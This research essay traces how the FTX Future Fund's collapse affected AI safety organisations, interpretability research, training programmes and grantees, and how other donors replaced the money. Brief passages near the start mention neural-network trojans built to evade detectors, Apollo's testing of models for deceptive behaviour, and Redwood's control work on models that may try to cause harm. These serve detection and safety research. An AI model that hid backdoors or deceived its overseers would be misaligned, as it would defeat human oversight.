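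*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that drew 1,210 submissions from seventy teams. A detector's score was how often it ranked a random network with a trojan above a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The best existing method the organisers tried scored 73.7%, and the winning team scored 99.98%. In the final round, entrants faced trojans that another team had designed to escape detection. Existing methods scored about 60% at best, while the winners scored 100%. A trojan that evades existing detectors may therefore be easy to find with a better one.

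Reconstructing triggers was much harder. The best team's guesses scored only 28.4% for overlap with the real triggers, though existing methods scored under 7%. All these networks classified images and were small by 2022 standards, so the near-perfect scores don't mean that anyone could have checked a large language model for hidden behaviour.

In their paper, Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for providing the prize fund but don't explain why the Future Fund's $50,000 wasn't used. FTX may never have sent it, or CAIS may have preferred not to hand out money that the estate could reclaim. The organisers ran a second edition at NeurIPS in 2023, which moved from image classifiers to large language models.

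The verdict is again "unaffected". FTX was also less important to this line of research than to CAIS, since US government researchers had been running a trojan detection competition since 2019. The track for building evasive trojans was new, and the promised prizes may have made it happen slightly sooner.

Open Philanthropy could protect both contests for roughly $100,000 because their prizes were small and most of the work was done. For a much larger contest, Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* had offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the Fund's assumptions about the future of AI. After resigning, Beckstead added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and encouraged people to save their entries for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023.

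### Evaluation groups founded after the collapse

New groups soon began similar work. Apollo Research launched in London in spring 2023, about six months after the bankruptcy, to test AI models for deceptive behaviour. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Apollo never had a Future Fund grant to lose, so it is tempting to compare it with ARC and CAIS.

Apollo's launch shows that a new evaluation team could raise money without FTX. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $643,000 from Tallinn to Apollo in the second half of 2023, about half as much as ARC's entire FTX grant, and another $251,000 in 2024. A group with no track record would probably have struggled to raise this much if the collapse had frightened donors away from evaluation.

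But Apollo can't serve as a strict comparison group because it has no output from before November 2022, and so no earlier trend to compare with ARC's. It also started after ChatGPT had made it much easier to raise money for work on AI risk. For every group that started in 2023, there may be another that would have started with FTX money but never did, and nobody keeps a list of those. The Future Fund had wanted to find founders and help them grow quickly, so without it the field could have missed out on several new organisations even while Apollo was hiring.

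The new groups are better evidence on whether FTX's money drove evaluation as a whole. By the end of 2023, METR, Apollo and a government institute were all doing some version of this work, so someone would probably have begun testing models for dangerous abilities within a year or two even if the Future Fund had never opened. The later groups did build on ARC's work, though. ARC had already tested GPT-4 and shown that a leading company would let outsiders examine a model before its release. If ARC had needed FTX's money to do that, the later groups would have depended partly on FTX too, but ARC's finances suggest that it didn't need the money.

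Apollo has since moved some way from relying only on gifts. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed the recipient as Apollo Research PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company that can charge for its work and earn profits while pursuing a stated public purpose. Apollo still received $9,000 from Tallinn in that round and $306,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures, the largest known donor to CAIS.

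## Case histories: interpretability research

Evaluation groups got their FTX money as grants, which could stop halfway or end in a demand for repayment. Interpretability research received hardly any FTX grants. The largest FTX-linked sum connected to interpretability was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, which has a leading interpretability team. That is about 17 times the roughly $30 million the Future Fund gave or promised to AI safety in total. FTX received shares in return, so its bankruptcy took no cash out of Anthropic.

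### What FTX bought

SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* reported the funding round on 29 April 2022. Bankman-Fried led it, and Ellison, Singh and Jaan Tallinn also invested. FTX's $500 million was 86% of the round and about 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had announced raising since its founding in early 2021.

FTX had apparently committed the money some months earlier. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, FTX invested in late 2021 and got 13.5% of Anthropic. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $3.7 billion, though it still had only around 40 employees in April 2022.

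FTX's money bought shares in Anthropic, so Anthropic did not owe FTX any repayment. The FTX estate could sell those shares, whereas a grant would have left it with nothing to sell. To get cash for the shares, the estate had to find a buyer, and the money would come from that buyer rather than from Anthropic.

The fraudulent-transfer claims that threatened charities also applied poorly to Anthropic. Unlike a charity, Anthropic could show that it had given fair value, because FTX had received shares that were soon worth more than it had paid.

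*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* missed this difference in December 2022. It warned that AI organisations might have to return much of their FTX money, but about 94% of that money was the investment in Anthropic.

When FTX collapsed, Anthropic lost an investor that might have joined its later funding rounds, and its association with FTX became awkward. Neither seems to have deterred other investors for long. By the time FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake in 2024, Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from Amazon and others.

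### The sale of the shares

In early February 2024 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell the shares in portions at different times. FTX's stake had shrunk to about 8% because Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors since 2021. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* based its $1.4 billion figure on a recent valuation of Anthropic at about $18 billion. A judge approved the plan later that month, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*.

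The FTX estate sold its Anthropic stake in two batches. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* uses court documents to describe the first sale, in March. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024) gives 31 May as the date of the court filing for the second, and Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale* gives the number of shares and the price.

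| Sale | Shares | Price per share | Total | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 29.5 million | about $30 | $884M | ATIC, an Abu Dhabi investment company ($500M) |
| May–June 2024 | 15 million | about $30 | $452M | G Squared, a venture capital fund ($135M) |
| Both | 44.5 million | about $30 | $1.34B | – |

Some press reports misstate these totals. BeInCrypto's figure of $800 million is too low for the two sales combined. Grigera Naón writes that the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, paid the whole $1.34 billion, but The Block reports that the firm spent $100 million in the first sale.

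FTX's estate received about 2.7 times what FTX had paid for its stake in an AI company, and about 19 times the $70 million that the estate's lawyers had collected from non-profits by mid-March 2024. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) lists the stake among the reasons customers were likely to get their money back. The investment turned out far better for FTX's creditors than grants to AI researchers did, regardless of what each did for safety.

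### Anthropic's papers before and after the collapse

Anthropic's interpretability team published important papers on both sides of November 2022. The table gives the main ones.

| Date | Paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | How language models with at most two layers compute their outputs |
| March 2022 | *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | How models spot a pattern in their input and continue it |
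| September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | How a network can store more concepts than it has neurons |
| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Separating those concepts in a one-layer model |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Doing the same in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model |
| March 2025 | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Tracing the steps behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers |

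The papers form one line of research. In a neural network, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one reveals little. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied why this happens. *Towards Monosemanticity* then tried a remedy, a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It represents the first network's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of the features matched something a person could name. The 2024 paper applied the method to a far larger model and found millions of features.

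The September 2022 and October 2023 papers came thirteen months apart, probably because the problem was hard. The FTX collapse is a less likely explanation, since the team lost no cash and published shorter pieces in between.

Anthropic's steady run of papers after FTX collapsed in November 2022 also doesn't show whether the company needed FTX's money, because Anthropic kept the $500 million and never had to work without it.

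FTX very probably didn't drive the early papers. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million in funding in May 2021, it already listed interpretable systems among its goals, and its staff had worked on interpretability before. The first paper in the table appeared that December, which means much of the research must have come before FTX's money or at about the same time. Work on two-layer models is also cheap by the standards of AI companies.

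The later papers are harder to judge. Anthropic said the 2022 round would help it build "large-scale experimental infrastructure", and *Scaling Monosemanticity* depended on having a large model to study. Without FTX, Anthropic might have found another investor, but the others in the round had put in only about $80 million between them, and ChatGPT hadn't yet shown that language models could sell. A smaller Anthropic would probably have trained its large models later. By 2024, when the paper came out, Anthropic had billions from elsewhere, so FTX's money at most helped the paper appear sooner.

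Work outside Anthropic also provides some evidence that the central idea of *Towards Monosemanticity* would have been tried anyway. In September 2023, about three weeks before that paper appeared, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which used the same basic method on small public models, without Anthropic's resources. This suggests that Anthropic's resources accelerated the research rather than drove it, though Cunningham and colleagues were building on Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition.

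### Looking for interpretability in the grant lists

None of the 34 AI entries on the Future Fund's July 2022 lists mentions interpretability, so there are no named interpretability recipients whose later work and funding anyone could trace.

Some grants with vaguer descriptions may have funded interpretability work. Thomas Kwa's $37,500 grant was described only as being for research on AI safety. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper that used interpretability to prove how accurate small models were, but a three-month grant two years earlier can't have contributed much to it.

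The lists also omit at least 42 of the 76 AI grants the Fund had made by mid-June. Future Fund staff mentioned more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend the summer on research and study, mostly in AI safety. I would be surprised if none of these students chose interpretability, since a small model runs on one ordinary computer. But twenty such grants would total at most $400,000, and the summer they covered ended before the Fund collapsed in November.

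The Fund's total AI commitments put a rough limit on the hidden money. By June, it had committed about $20 million to AI. Subtracting the $13.7 million on the lists and the $5 million staff-led grant leaves a little over $1 million, or perhaps two or three times that, because the dates and categories don't quite match. If a quarter of the remainder went to interpretability, the field got between $300,000 and $1 million from it. That would have mattered to the recipients, but it couldn't have decided the field's fate.

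The $5 million for Ought was meant to address a related worry in a different way. Ought wanted AI systems to work through tasks in steps that people could supervise, so that users would have less need to look inside the network. Counting this as interpretability would make FTX a major funder of the field, but it would also stretch the term to cover almost any attempt to make AI understandable.

### Who paid for small projects

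Other donors supported individuals and small groups. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, for research, free course materials and a mentorship programme. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team also made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), lists a $220,000 stipend for Alexander Turner to spend a year on research that included interpretability.

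The same team gave Jessica Rumbelow seed money for a new organisation. The plan, as described in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*, was to automate interpretability methods, sell applications and use the income to fund long-term research. Rumbelow later launched the company, Leap Laboratories. If it works, this model would make an interpretability group less dependent on donors, but it also gives the group a reason to study what customers will pay for.

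Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling* shows a more precarious arrangement. The LTFF paid Bryce Meyer $50,000 in April 2023 to work on free software for other researchers. In July 2025, Meyer received another $30,000 in bridge funding for TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models. Shared tools still depended on small, short grants more than two years after FTX failed, which suggests the problem didn't begin or end with FTX.

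Two more grants went to developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $50,900 for one such project in the second half of 2023. Manifund, a platform that uses regrantors much as the Future Fund did, gave Timaeus, a research group in the same field, its first funding. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* credits that grant with speeding up the research "by months".

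Richardson worked for Manifund and described the review as low-confidence, so this is weak evidence. But he directly estimated the effect of early money on an interpretability group, and concluded that it prevented a delay. A similar group that lost a Future Fund regrant might also have been delayed by months, if another donor was willing to step in.

### Groups without FTX grants

Google DeepMind's interpretability team comes closest to a group that FTX couldn't have harmed directly, because Google pays for it. In 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. But Anthropic had helped develop this method, and the team's leader, Neel Nanda, had worked on Anthropic's first major interpretability paper. If FTX's money sped up Anthropic, it may have sped up DeepMind too. A difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts DeepMind's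 progress from Anthropic's, would then understate the effect of FTX's money.

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, is a worse comparison. On 1 November 2022, the day before the trouble at FTX became public, its researchers and their collaborators posted a paper tracing how a small language model predicts which of two people a sentence should name next. Redwood later turned mainly to AI control, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Its output of interpretability papers would therefore fall after the collapse, but that shift is a simpler explanation than FTX's collapse.

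Redwood's funding doesn't make it a clean comparison either, because its main supporter, Open Philanthropy, was also rescuing FTX's grantees. Redwood's absence from the Future Fund's July lists doesn't prove that it had no FTX money at stake, since those lists also omit CAIS and ARC.

University laboratories can draw on government money as well as private donors. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million to a project based at Northeastern University that gives researchers the computing power to study the inner workings of large models. No FTX grantee in interpretability is known to have stood to lose that much. ChatGPT also brought universities more students and attention, so their growth after 2022 is no better a guide to what would have happened in a normal year.

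The collapse therefore shows almost nothing about why interpretability grew. Commercial money is a more obvious possible cause. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, partly for safety and interpretability research (Anthropic, 2026), and FTX's $500 million investment is less than 1% of that. But FTX invested when Anthropic was a small research company with no commercial product, and FTX's failure a year later does not show whether anyone else would have done the same.

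## Case histories: training, prizes, shared infrastructure and individuals

The evaluation groups had savings or soon found new donors, and Anthropic kept its money. Organisations that spent their grants as fast as they arrived, and students living on a single grant, are more likely to have stopped work. But few of them are recorded as having done so, and the best-documented damage was to an organisation that survived.

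### Lightcone's $4 million

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. In 2022 it also ran the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley. The Future Fund's public lists show $2 million for Lightcone, but Lightcone's director, Oliver Habryka, puts its FTX grants at about $4 million. Lightcone was then spending roughly $8 million a year, so the grants equaled about half its annual spending, more than twice the 22% that the lists suggest.

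Lightcone received the payments between March and October 2022. By the time FTX failed, it had spent nearly all the money on the offices and the two websites. The estate could still demand the money back, and Lightcone had very little left to repay it with.

FTX had also put up a $1 million deposit for Lightcone's purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley. The sale closed on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy, and the deposit was due to go back to FTX. But the company holding it couldn't reach anyone at FTX who would take it. In 2024, Habryka believed that the company still had the money, and said Lightcone had never owned it.

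Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023, after paying its renovation bills, and was in the red until about the third quarter. Habryka asked his two biggest remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. Unlike Effective Ventures, Lightcone had no donors at this point who agreed to their money going towards a settlement.

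Meanwhile the estate was trying to reach him, and Habryka left at least some of its messages unanswered. He spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, who told him to wait before replying because anything he said could be used against Lightcone. He later called this advice "kind of a mistake". Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000, apparently out of some $900,000 in cash and other assets. The estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer and sued in May 2024.

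The FTX estate sought $4.9 million, including the hotel deposit. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) reports that the money was spent on the hotel, but by Habryka's account only the deposit was related to it. One defendant listed by PacerMonitor, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., was a separate non-profit that Habryka had set up for future projects. The FTX trouble had delayed his plans for it, and its only activity so far had been receiving $50 in its bank account.

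The two sides settled later that year for $1.7 million. In a late 2024 appeal to donors, Lightcone Infrastructure described this as returning around half of its FTX money, but $1.7 million is closer to 43% of the $4 million it received. Legal fees came to about $600,000, or another 15%. The settlement and fees together cost Lightcone roughly $2.3 million after it had spent the grants, and the estate got about $1 million more than Lightcone had first offered.

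Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million. Of this, $1.29 million was an advance on future donations, and the other $410,000 was in effect a gift. When the fund recommends that Tallinn give Lightcone money, he expects to pay only half until the unpaid halves add up to $1.29 million, which would take about $2.6 million in recommendations. Lightcone will therefore receive less from Tallinn for years after its lawsuit ended, because of money it spent in 2022.

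### Losing Open Philanthropy as well

Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million. The FTX collapse caused only part of this drop, because Lightcone also lost Open Philanthropy's funding in a separate decision.

Lightcone lost its Open Philanthropy funding in stages. At some point after September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2.96 million over two years. Most of this was for LessWrong and exploratory work, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. By late 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most Open Philanthropy grants, would no longer accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone.

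Lightcone Infrastructure attributes this to concern about the reputation of Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures. Good Ventures had also ruled out almost any project that helped build the rationality community, the movement around LessWrong that tries to improve how people reason. As far as Habryka knew, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. The FTX scandal may have made Moskovitz more careful about his reputation, but there is no direct evidence of that in Lightcone's case.

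Habryka's rough estimate of what happened to Lightcone's funding makes it possible to separate the two losses.

| Funder | Share of funding in 2022 | Share left in late 2024 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | One third | None | Bankruptcy |
| Open Philanthropy | One third | None | Good Ventures' decision |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One third | One sixth | Half of each grant goes to repay the advance |

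On these figures, Lightcone lost five sixths of its 2022 funding. FTX accounts for three fifths of the loss, including the missing grants and the cost of the settlement, and Open Philanthropy accounts for the rest. Habryka calls the estimate extremely rough, and it leaves out new donors. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave $1 million in 2023.

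Some of the shrinkage would have happened anyway, because about $6 million of Lightcone's spending had gone to a one-time renovation of the hotel. Without the building work, its spending averaged about $2.3 million a year from 2020 to early 2023. At $3 million, Lightcone was no smaller than it had been before the boom. FTX had also encouraged it to expand aggressively, so FTX was partly responsible for the peak as well as the fall.

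### What happened to Lightcone's projects

Lightcone had planned to move the Lightcone Offices to the hotel, but closed them instead, announcing in 2023 that they would shut by the end of March. Between 500 and 600 people had used the offices since August 2021, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, and rent, food and contractors had cost about $110,000 a month.

Money was only one of the reasons Lightcone closed the offices. Habryka wanted a "clean break" from the arrangement, and he and his colleagues had begun to doubt, in large part because of FTX's fraud, whether the people they were helping were making the world better. The verdict on the offices is "undecidable" because Lightcone might have closed them even with more money, and without those doubts it might have responded to a shortage by looking for another donor.

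LessWrong is an easier case. It was running long before the Future Fund existed, and Open Philanthropy supported it through the worst of the crisis. Traffic peaked in 2023, when ChatGPT brought in new readers, and fell back in 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure suspects that the FTX collapse also drove some readers away, though fewer than it drove from sites closer to effective altruism. In December 2025, Lightcone reported almost twice as many users as in previous years. The verdict on LessWrong is "unaffected", although for six to eight months in 2024 its staff worked for about half their usual pay and Habryka took no salary.

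The hotel, which Lightcone had bought for $16.5 million, became Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and research programmes. FTX contributed only the deposit. Tallinn provided the mortgage, and most of the other renovation money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. But Lightcone's director thinks FTX was essential because, although the campus makes sense in hindsight even without FTX, nobody would have taken the risk beforehand.

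This is the clearest claim by any recipient that FTX caused a project to exist, and it comes from the person best placed to know, but he is guessing what other people would have done. His account is plausible because donors who expected FTX to keep giving could afford to risk money on a large building. Lighthaven is best classed as "driven", though mostly by the prospect of FTX money rather than the money itself.

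Lighthaven was a gamble, but its rental income nearly covered its running costs in 2025. It cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and brought in about $3.2 million.

The lawsuit also delayed a project that doesn't appear in grant records. After Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, Habryka wanted to start something similar in Berkeley. He put the idea aside while the estate was suing, because Lightcone might lose its assets and was therefore a poor place to start an institute. In late 2024 he hoped to return to the idea.

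Lightcone still depends on repeated fundraising appeals. In December 2025 it needed about $2 million for the coming year and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, about $57,000 more than it needed to stay open. If Lightcone eventually closes, FTX will be one of several causes.

### Contests and training programmes

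The AI Worldview Prize, which offered a top award of $1.5 million, was the largest contest that FTX's failure ended. Open Philanthropy ran a replacement in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, and the best essays won $50,000 each.

People still wrote essays after the top prize shrank by a factor of thirty, to $50,000. Many of those who argue about AI timelines do it for free on LessWrong, so the extra money may not have bought much. It could have attracted economists or machine learning researchers who would not enter for $50,000, but we can't know what they would have written. The verdict is "accelerated" because a smaller contest took place some months later.

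ML Safety Scholars, the nine-week summer course, ran in 2022 as planned. Its grant of up to $490,000 came to about $4,900 a student if all 100 places were filled. CAIS, which organised it, later taught similar material in a cheaper online course, but the paid summer course doesn't seem to have run again.

CAIS was only a few months old that summer and had almost no income apart from FTX's, so it could hardly have paid a hundred students alone. In 2023 it had millions of dollars from Good Ventures and still didn't repeat the course. The 2022 course therefore looks "driven" by FTX. Other groups were teaching AI safety online by then, so some of the students would presumably have learned the subject elsewhere, but probably fewer could have given up a summer for it.

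AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, brings together small teams of people, many of them newcomers, to work on research projects for a few months. The Future Fund's $290,000 was partly for meeting in person. After the collapse, the camp continued mostly online. In January 2024 the organisers warned that the current edition might be the last because they were running it without funding, but the camp then found enough money to continue.

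The camp started without FTX and outlived it, so it didn't depend on FTX to exist. The money would have made it larger and more comfortable, so the verdict is "accelerated". But the warning came fourteen months after the bankruptcy, when the LTFF, an obvious alternative donor, was also short of money. That shortage may have contributed to the warning as much as the lost grant did.

The Atlas Fellowship gave scholarships to talented high school students and ran a summer programme for them. The Future Fund committed $5 million to it. Open Philanthropy's *Atlas Fellowship* lists three grants totalling $8.8 million, including $5 million for the same scholarships and programme. Effective Ventures repaid the estate $2.5 million of FTX money meant for Atlas, so about half of FTX's commitment had apparently arrived.

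Atlas offered students $50,000 each in 2022 and $10,000 each in 2023. It seems to have kept going after losing a donor by reducing its awards, although its organisers may also have decided that $50,000 was more than a teenager needed. Open Philanthropy was willing to give so much that Atlas would almost certainly have run without FTX, on a smaller scale, so it counts as "accelerated". Atlas seems not to have run since 2023, but the loss of FTX can't explain much of that because Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.

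AI Impacts, a small research group, had an FTX grant of up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers when AI would outperform people. About 740 researchers answered in the summer of 2022, and AI Impacts published the results in August, three months before the collapse. A year later it ran the survey again with 2,778 respondents, so the project counts as unaffected, whatever happened to the grant.

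These groups all had some history or a powerful backer. A new organisation is a harder test, and the Fund's public lists include one in AI safety. *FTX grants*, a copy of those lists, records a $95,000 regrant to help create Apart Research, which would share research ideas and bring new people into the field. Apart found other donors and was still holding research competitions in 2025, but the early $95,000 may have been what convinced its founders to try. What they would have done without it is unknown, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

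### Levine's group and Ought

Lionel Levine's alignment group at Cornell is the best example of a university project that may have lost most of its money. The Future Fund had committed $1.5 million to it. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* records a grant of $342,645 for the same kind of work, which is 23% of the Future Fund's commitment.

The Cornell grant may have been meant to help make up for lost FTX money. It is almost the same size as the $350,000 over three years that Open Philanthropy gave Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, under a call for applications from people who had lost FTX funding. A grant of that size pays for roughly one junior researcher at a time, while $1.5 million could have supported several. But no public record shows how much of the $1.5 million Cornell had received by November, or whether it gave any back.

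Levine stayed interested in AI safety, as one would expect of a professor with a permanent job. In October 2024 he gave a talk in Cambridge, *Math for AI Safety*, on what mathematicians could contribute. He used activated random walk, a model from probability theory, to show where language models do well and badly at reasoning and coding. The students and collaborators the grant was supposed to pay were the ones who could lose their place in the project, and it isn't clear how many of them ever started. The verdict is "undecidable" because we don't know how much of the $1.5 million Cornell kept. If it kept everything, there was no loss to study, but if it received nothing, the group probably shrank by three quarters before it had properly begun.

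Ought had the largest AI regrant, a promised $5 million to build Elicit, which it was already developing. In 2023 Elicit separated from Ought as a public benefit corporation, with $9 million from investors. FTX's money could have sped up the product's development, but Elicit is very unlikely to have needed it to exist, so the verdict is "accelerated".

Elicit's change into a company may matter more than the money. The FTX Future Fund had paid for Elicit to make AI systems easier to supervise. A company has to build what researchers will pay for, and they mainly want help finding and summarising papers. The two goals overlap, since a tool that shows how it reached an answer is both easier to check and more useful to scientists. But when they conflict, a company with investors has less freedom to choose the safety research. American academics who replaced federal money with private money shifted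 their work in a similar way. Elicit might have become a company even if FTX had survived, though, because software that users will pay for is an obvious basis for a business.

### Students and independent researchers

Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. Howcroft (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, that he had a $158,000 Future Fund grant to cover fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. The money hadn't arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first bill.

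His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another source of funding. He couldn't, and he left on 1 February, four months after starting. Cambridge put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, so he could in principle have come back.

Kettnaker is the clearest case of someone whose work stopped because FTX's money stopped. All his funding came from FTX, no replacement arrived in time, and the cause isn't in doubt. Whether the grant had "driven" his research depends on whether he later resumed it. The Reuters report was published too early to show that, so the question is "undecidable". He would have needed more money eventually, because the grant would have covered less than three years of a course he expected to take four, but a student with a year or two of results is much easier to fund than one with six weeks.

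The timing was bad for anyone in his position. The Future of Life Institute, another funder of work on AI risk, offered doctoral fellowships that paid fees and a stipend for up to five years. The deadline was 15 November, four days after the bankruptcy, so a student who heard the news that Friday had a weekend and two working days to apply. The fellowship would not begin until the following year, and his field, philosophy of computer science, might not have qualified anyway.

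Students who had already been paid had a different problem, because a court might order them to return the money. Another of Howcroft's sources, an anonymous beneficiary in the US, had received more than $150,000 and was trying to give it back. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen people in Europe and the US with grants of $100,000 to $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, and many planned to wait and see. A researcher who is waiting may keep working, but spending the grant on next year's rent is risky.

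The collapse did less harm to people on short grants, since most of those grants were over by November. The lists name five people with grants for AI safety or alignment research. At least three stayed in the field. Thomas Kwa went on to METR, Aidan O'Gara to CAIS, and Aaron Scher to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At worst, the collapse left them one fewer place to apply for their next grant, so the verdict for them is "unaffected".

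Papers and staff pages show only who is still in the field, so they are not enough to conclude that 60% or more of individual grantees stayed. If the other two are harder to find, they may have left, or they may just have less public careers.

### How many people can be traced

The five are also unusual because most small grantees were never named. The July lists include only eight AI regrants under $50,000. By mid-June, the Fund had made 110 regrants of that size across all fields. If the share that went to AI was the same as for regrants overall, about 40 were for AI, and the lists cover perhaps one in five of them.

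Coverage is worst for the smallest grants. The smallest regrant on the lists is $25,000, so none of the university students with summer grants of $3,000 to $20,000 appears there. These students had the least commitment to the field and the least to show an employer in it, and were presumably the most likely to leave when the funding ended.

Even the number of student grantees is uncertain. The anonymous beneficiary believed, judging by online groups and forums, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. In June the Fund counted 119 grants of under $50,000 across all its areas, and some of those paid for prizes or events. The beneficiary's guess is probably too high, since the Fund would have had to make a great many student grants over the summer to reach the hundreds, but the true figure could easily be over a hundred.

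However, only one person is publicly known to have left a degree because of FTX. Howcroft implies there were others but names only Kettnaker, who had a large grant at a famous university and was willing to talk to a reporter about losing it.

Open Philanthropy's $753,162 for the career plans of people hit by the collapse would have paid for about 20 grants the size of Kwa's. There is a record somewhere of everyone who got that help, but not of those who never applied because they had already taken another job. These are the people whose work FTX's money may have driven. A survey of everyone on the Fund's internal list of grantees could still find them, but that list has never been public, and each year more of them will have changed their email address.

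## Field-wide records: replacement money and growth after 2022

Open Philanthropy was the donor best placed to replace FTX's money, but it paused most of its new grants for work on the long-term future on 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's staff resigned. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its two chief executives, said it would honour existing commitments and still consider urgent requests, including those from people who had lost funding from the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy now had many more projects to choose from and less to spend on them. Its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

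### Open Philanthropy's emergency call

On 16 November, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees hurt by the collapse of the FTX Future Fund. Grantees could apply if the Fund had not paid them everything it had promised, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. Others could apply if the collapse had disrupted their funding in another way, such as by cutting off a grantee who had planned to pass money on to them. The work had to concern AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. Applicants sent in what they had already written for the Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases.

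It didn't promise to make up everyone's losses. Staff would judge these applications by the same standard as any others, with some allowance for the value of stability. They expected that standard to rise and warned that they might turn down a sizeable fraction of the applications. They also declined to guarantee grantees against clawbacks. One commenter thought such a guarantee could backfire, because people are more willing to sue someone who has insurance.

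It isn't clear how much the call paid out. The only published total is $753,162 for individuals' career plans, and Open Philanthropy lists its grants to organisations separately. Adding the $350,000 for Tom Goldstein's group at Maryland gives $1.1 million, which is surely too low. Five months after the call, a reader asked how many grants it had led to and how large they were, but no full answer seems to have appeared. Berger lists the programme under effective altruism community growth, so anyone who adds up only Open Philanthropy's AI grants may miss some of the replacement money.

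The rescue also took up scarce staff time. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) writes that she started as a grantmaker in October 2022 and soon worked full-time on the FTX cases, until about late January. For most of the following year, she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants. By October 2023 she still hadn't had time to open application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety.

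Part of this shortage began before the collapse. Beckstead ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants until 2021, when he and two colleagues left for other jobs. For a while after that, nobody was clearly in charge of the grants. Open Philanthropy might have funded some of the projects he supported at FTX in 2022 if he had stayed.

### A higher bar for everyone

The pause lasted until about the end of December. To decide what Open Philanthropy could still afford, staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made for long-term causes over the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked donors had made. They then divided the ranking into tiers and calculated the cost of funding each tier and everything above it (Karnofsky, 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*).

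About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grant money in those 18 months had gone to projects that would clearly pass the new bar. Another 30% had gone to projects that would pass only under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money would qualify overall, so 45% would not have been granted under the new rules.

Many of the projects in that 45% had presumably never received FTX money, but the collapse made their funding less secure too. The collapse was one of Karnofsky's reasons for raising the bar, along with the fall in Meta's share price, which reduced Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, and growth in the number of people seeking money. Even with the higher bar, he expected total spending on long-term causes to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a donor.

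### Tallinn's money and Lightspeed Grants

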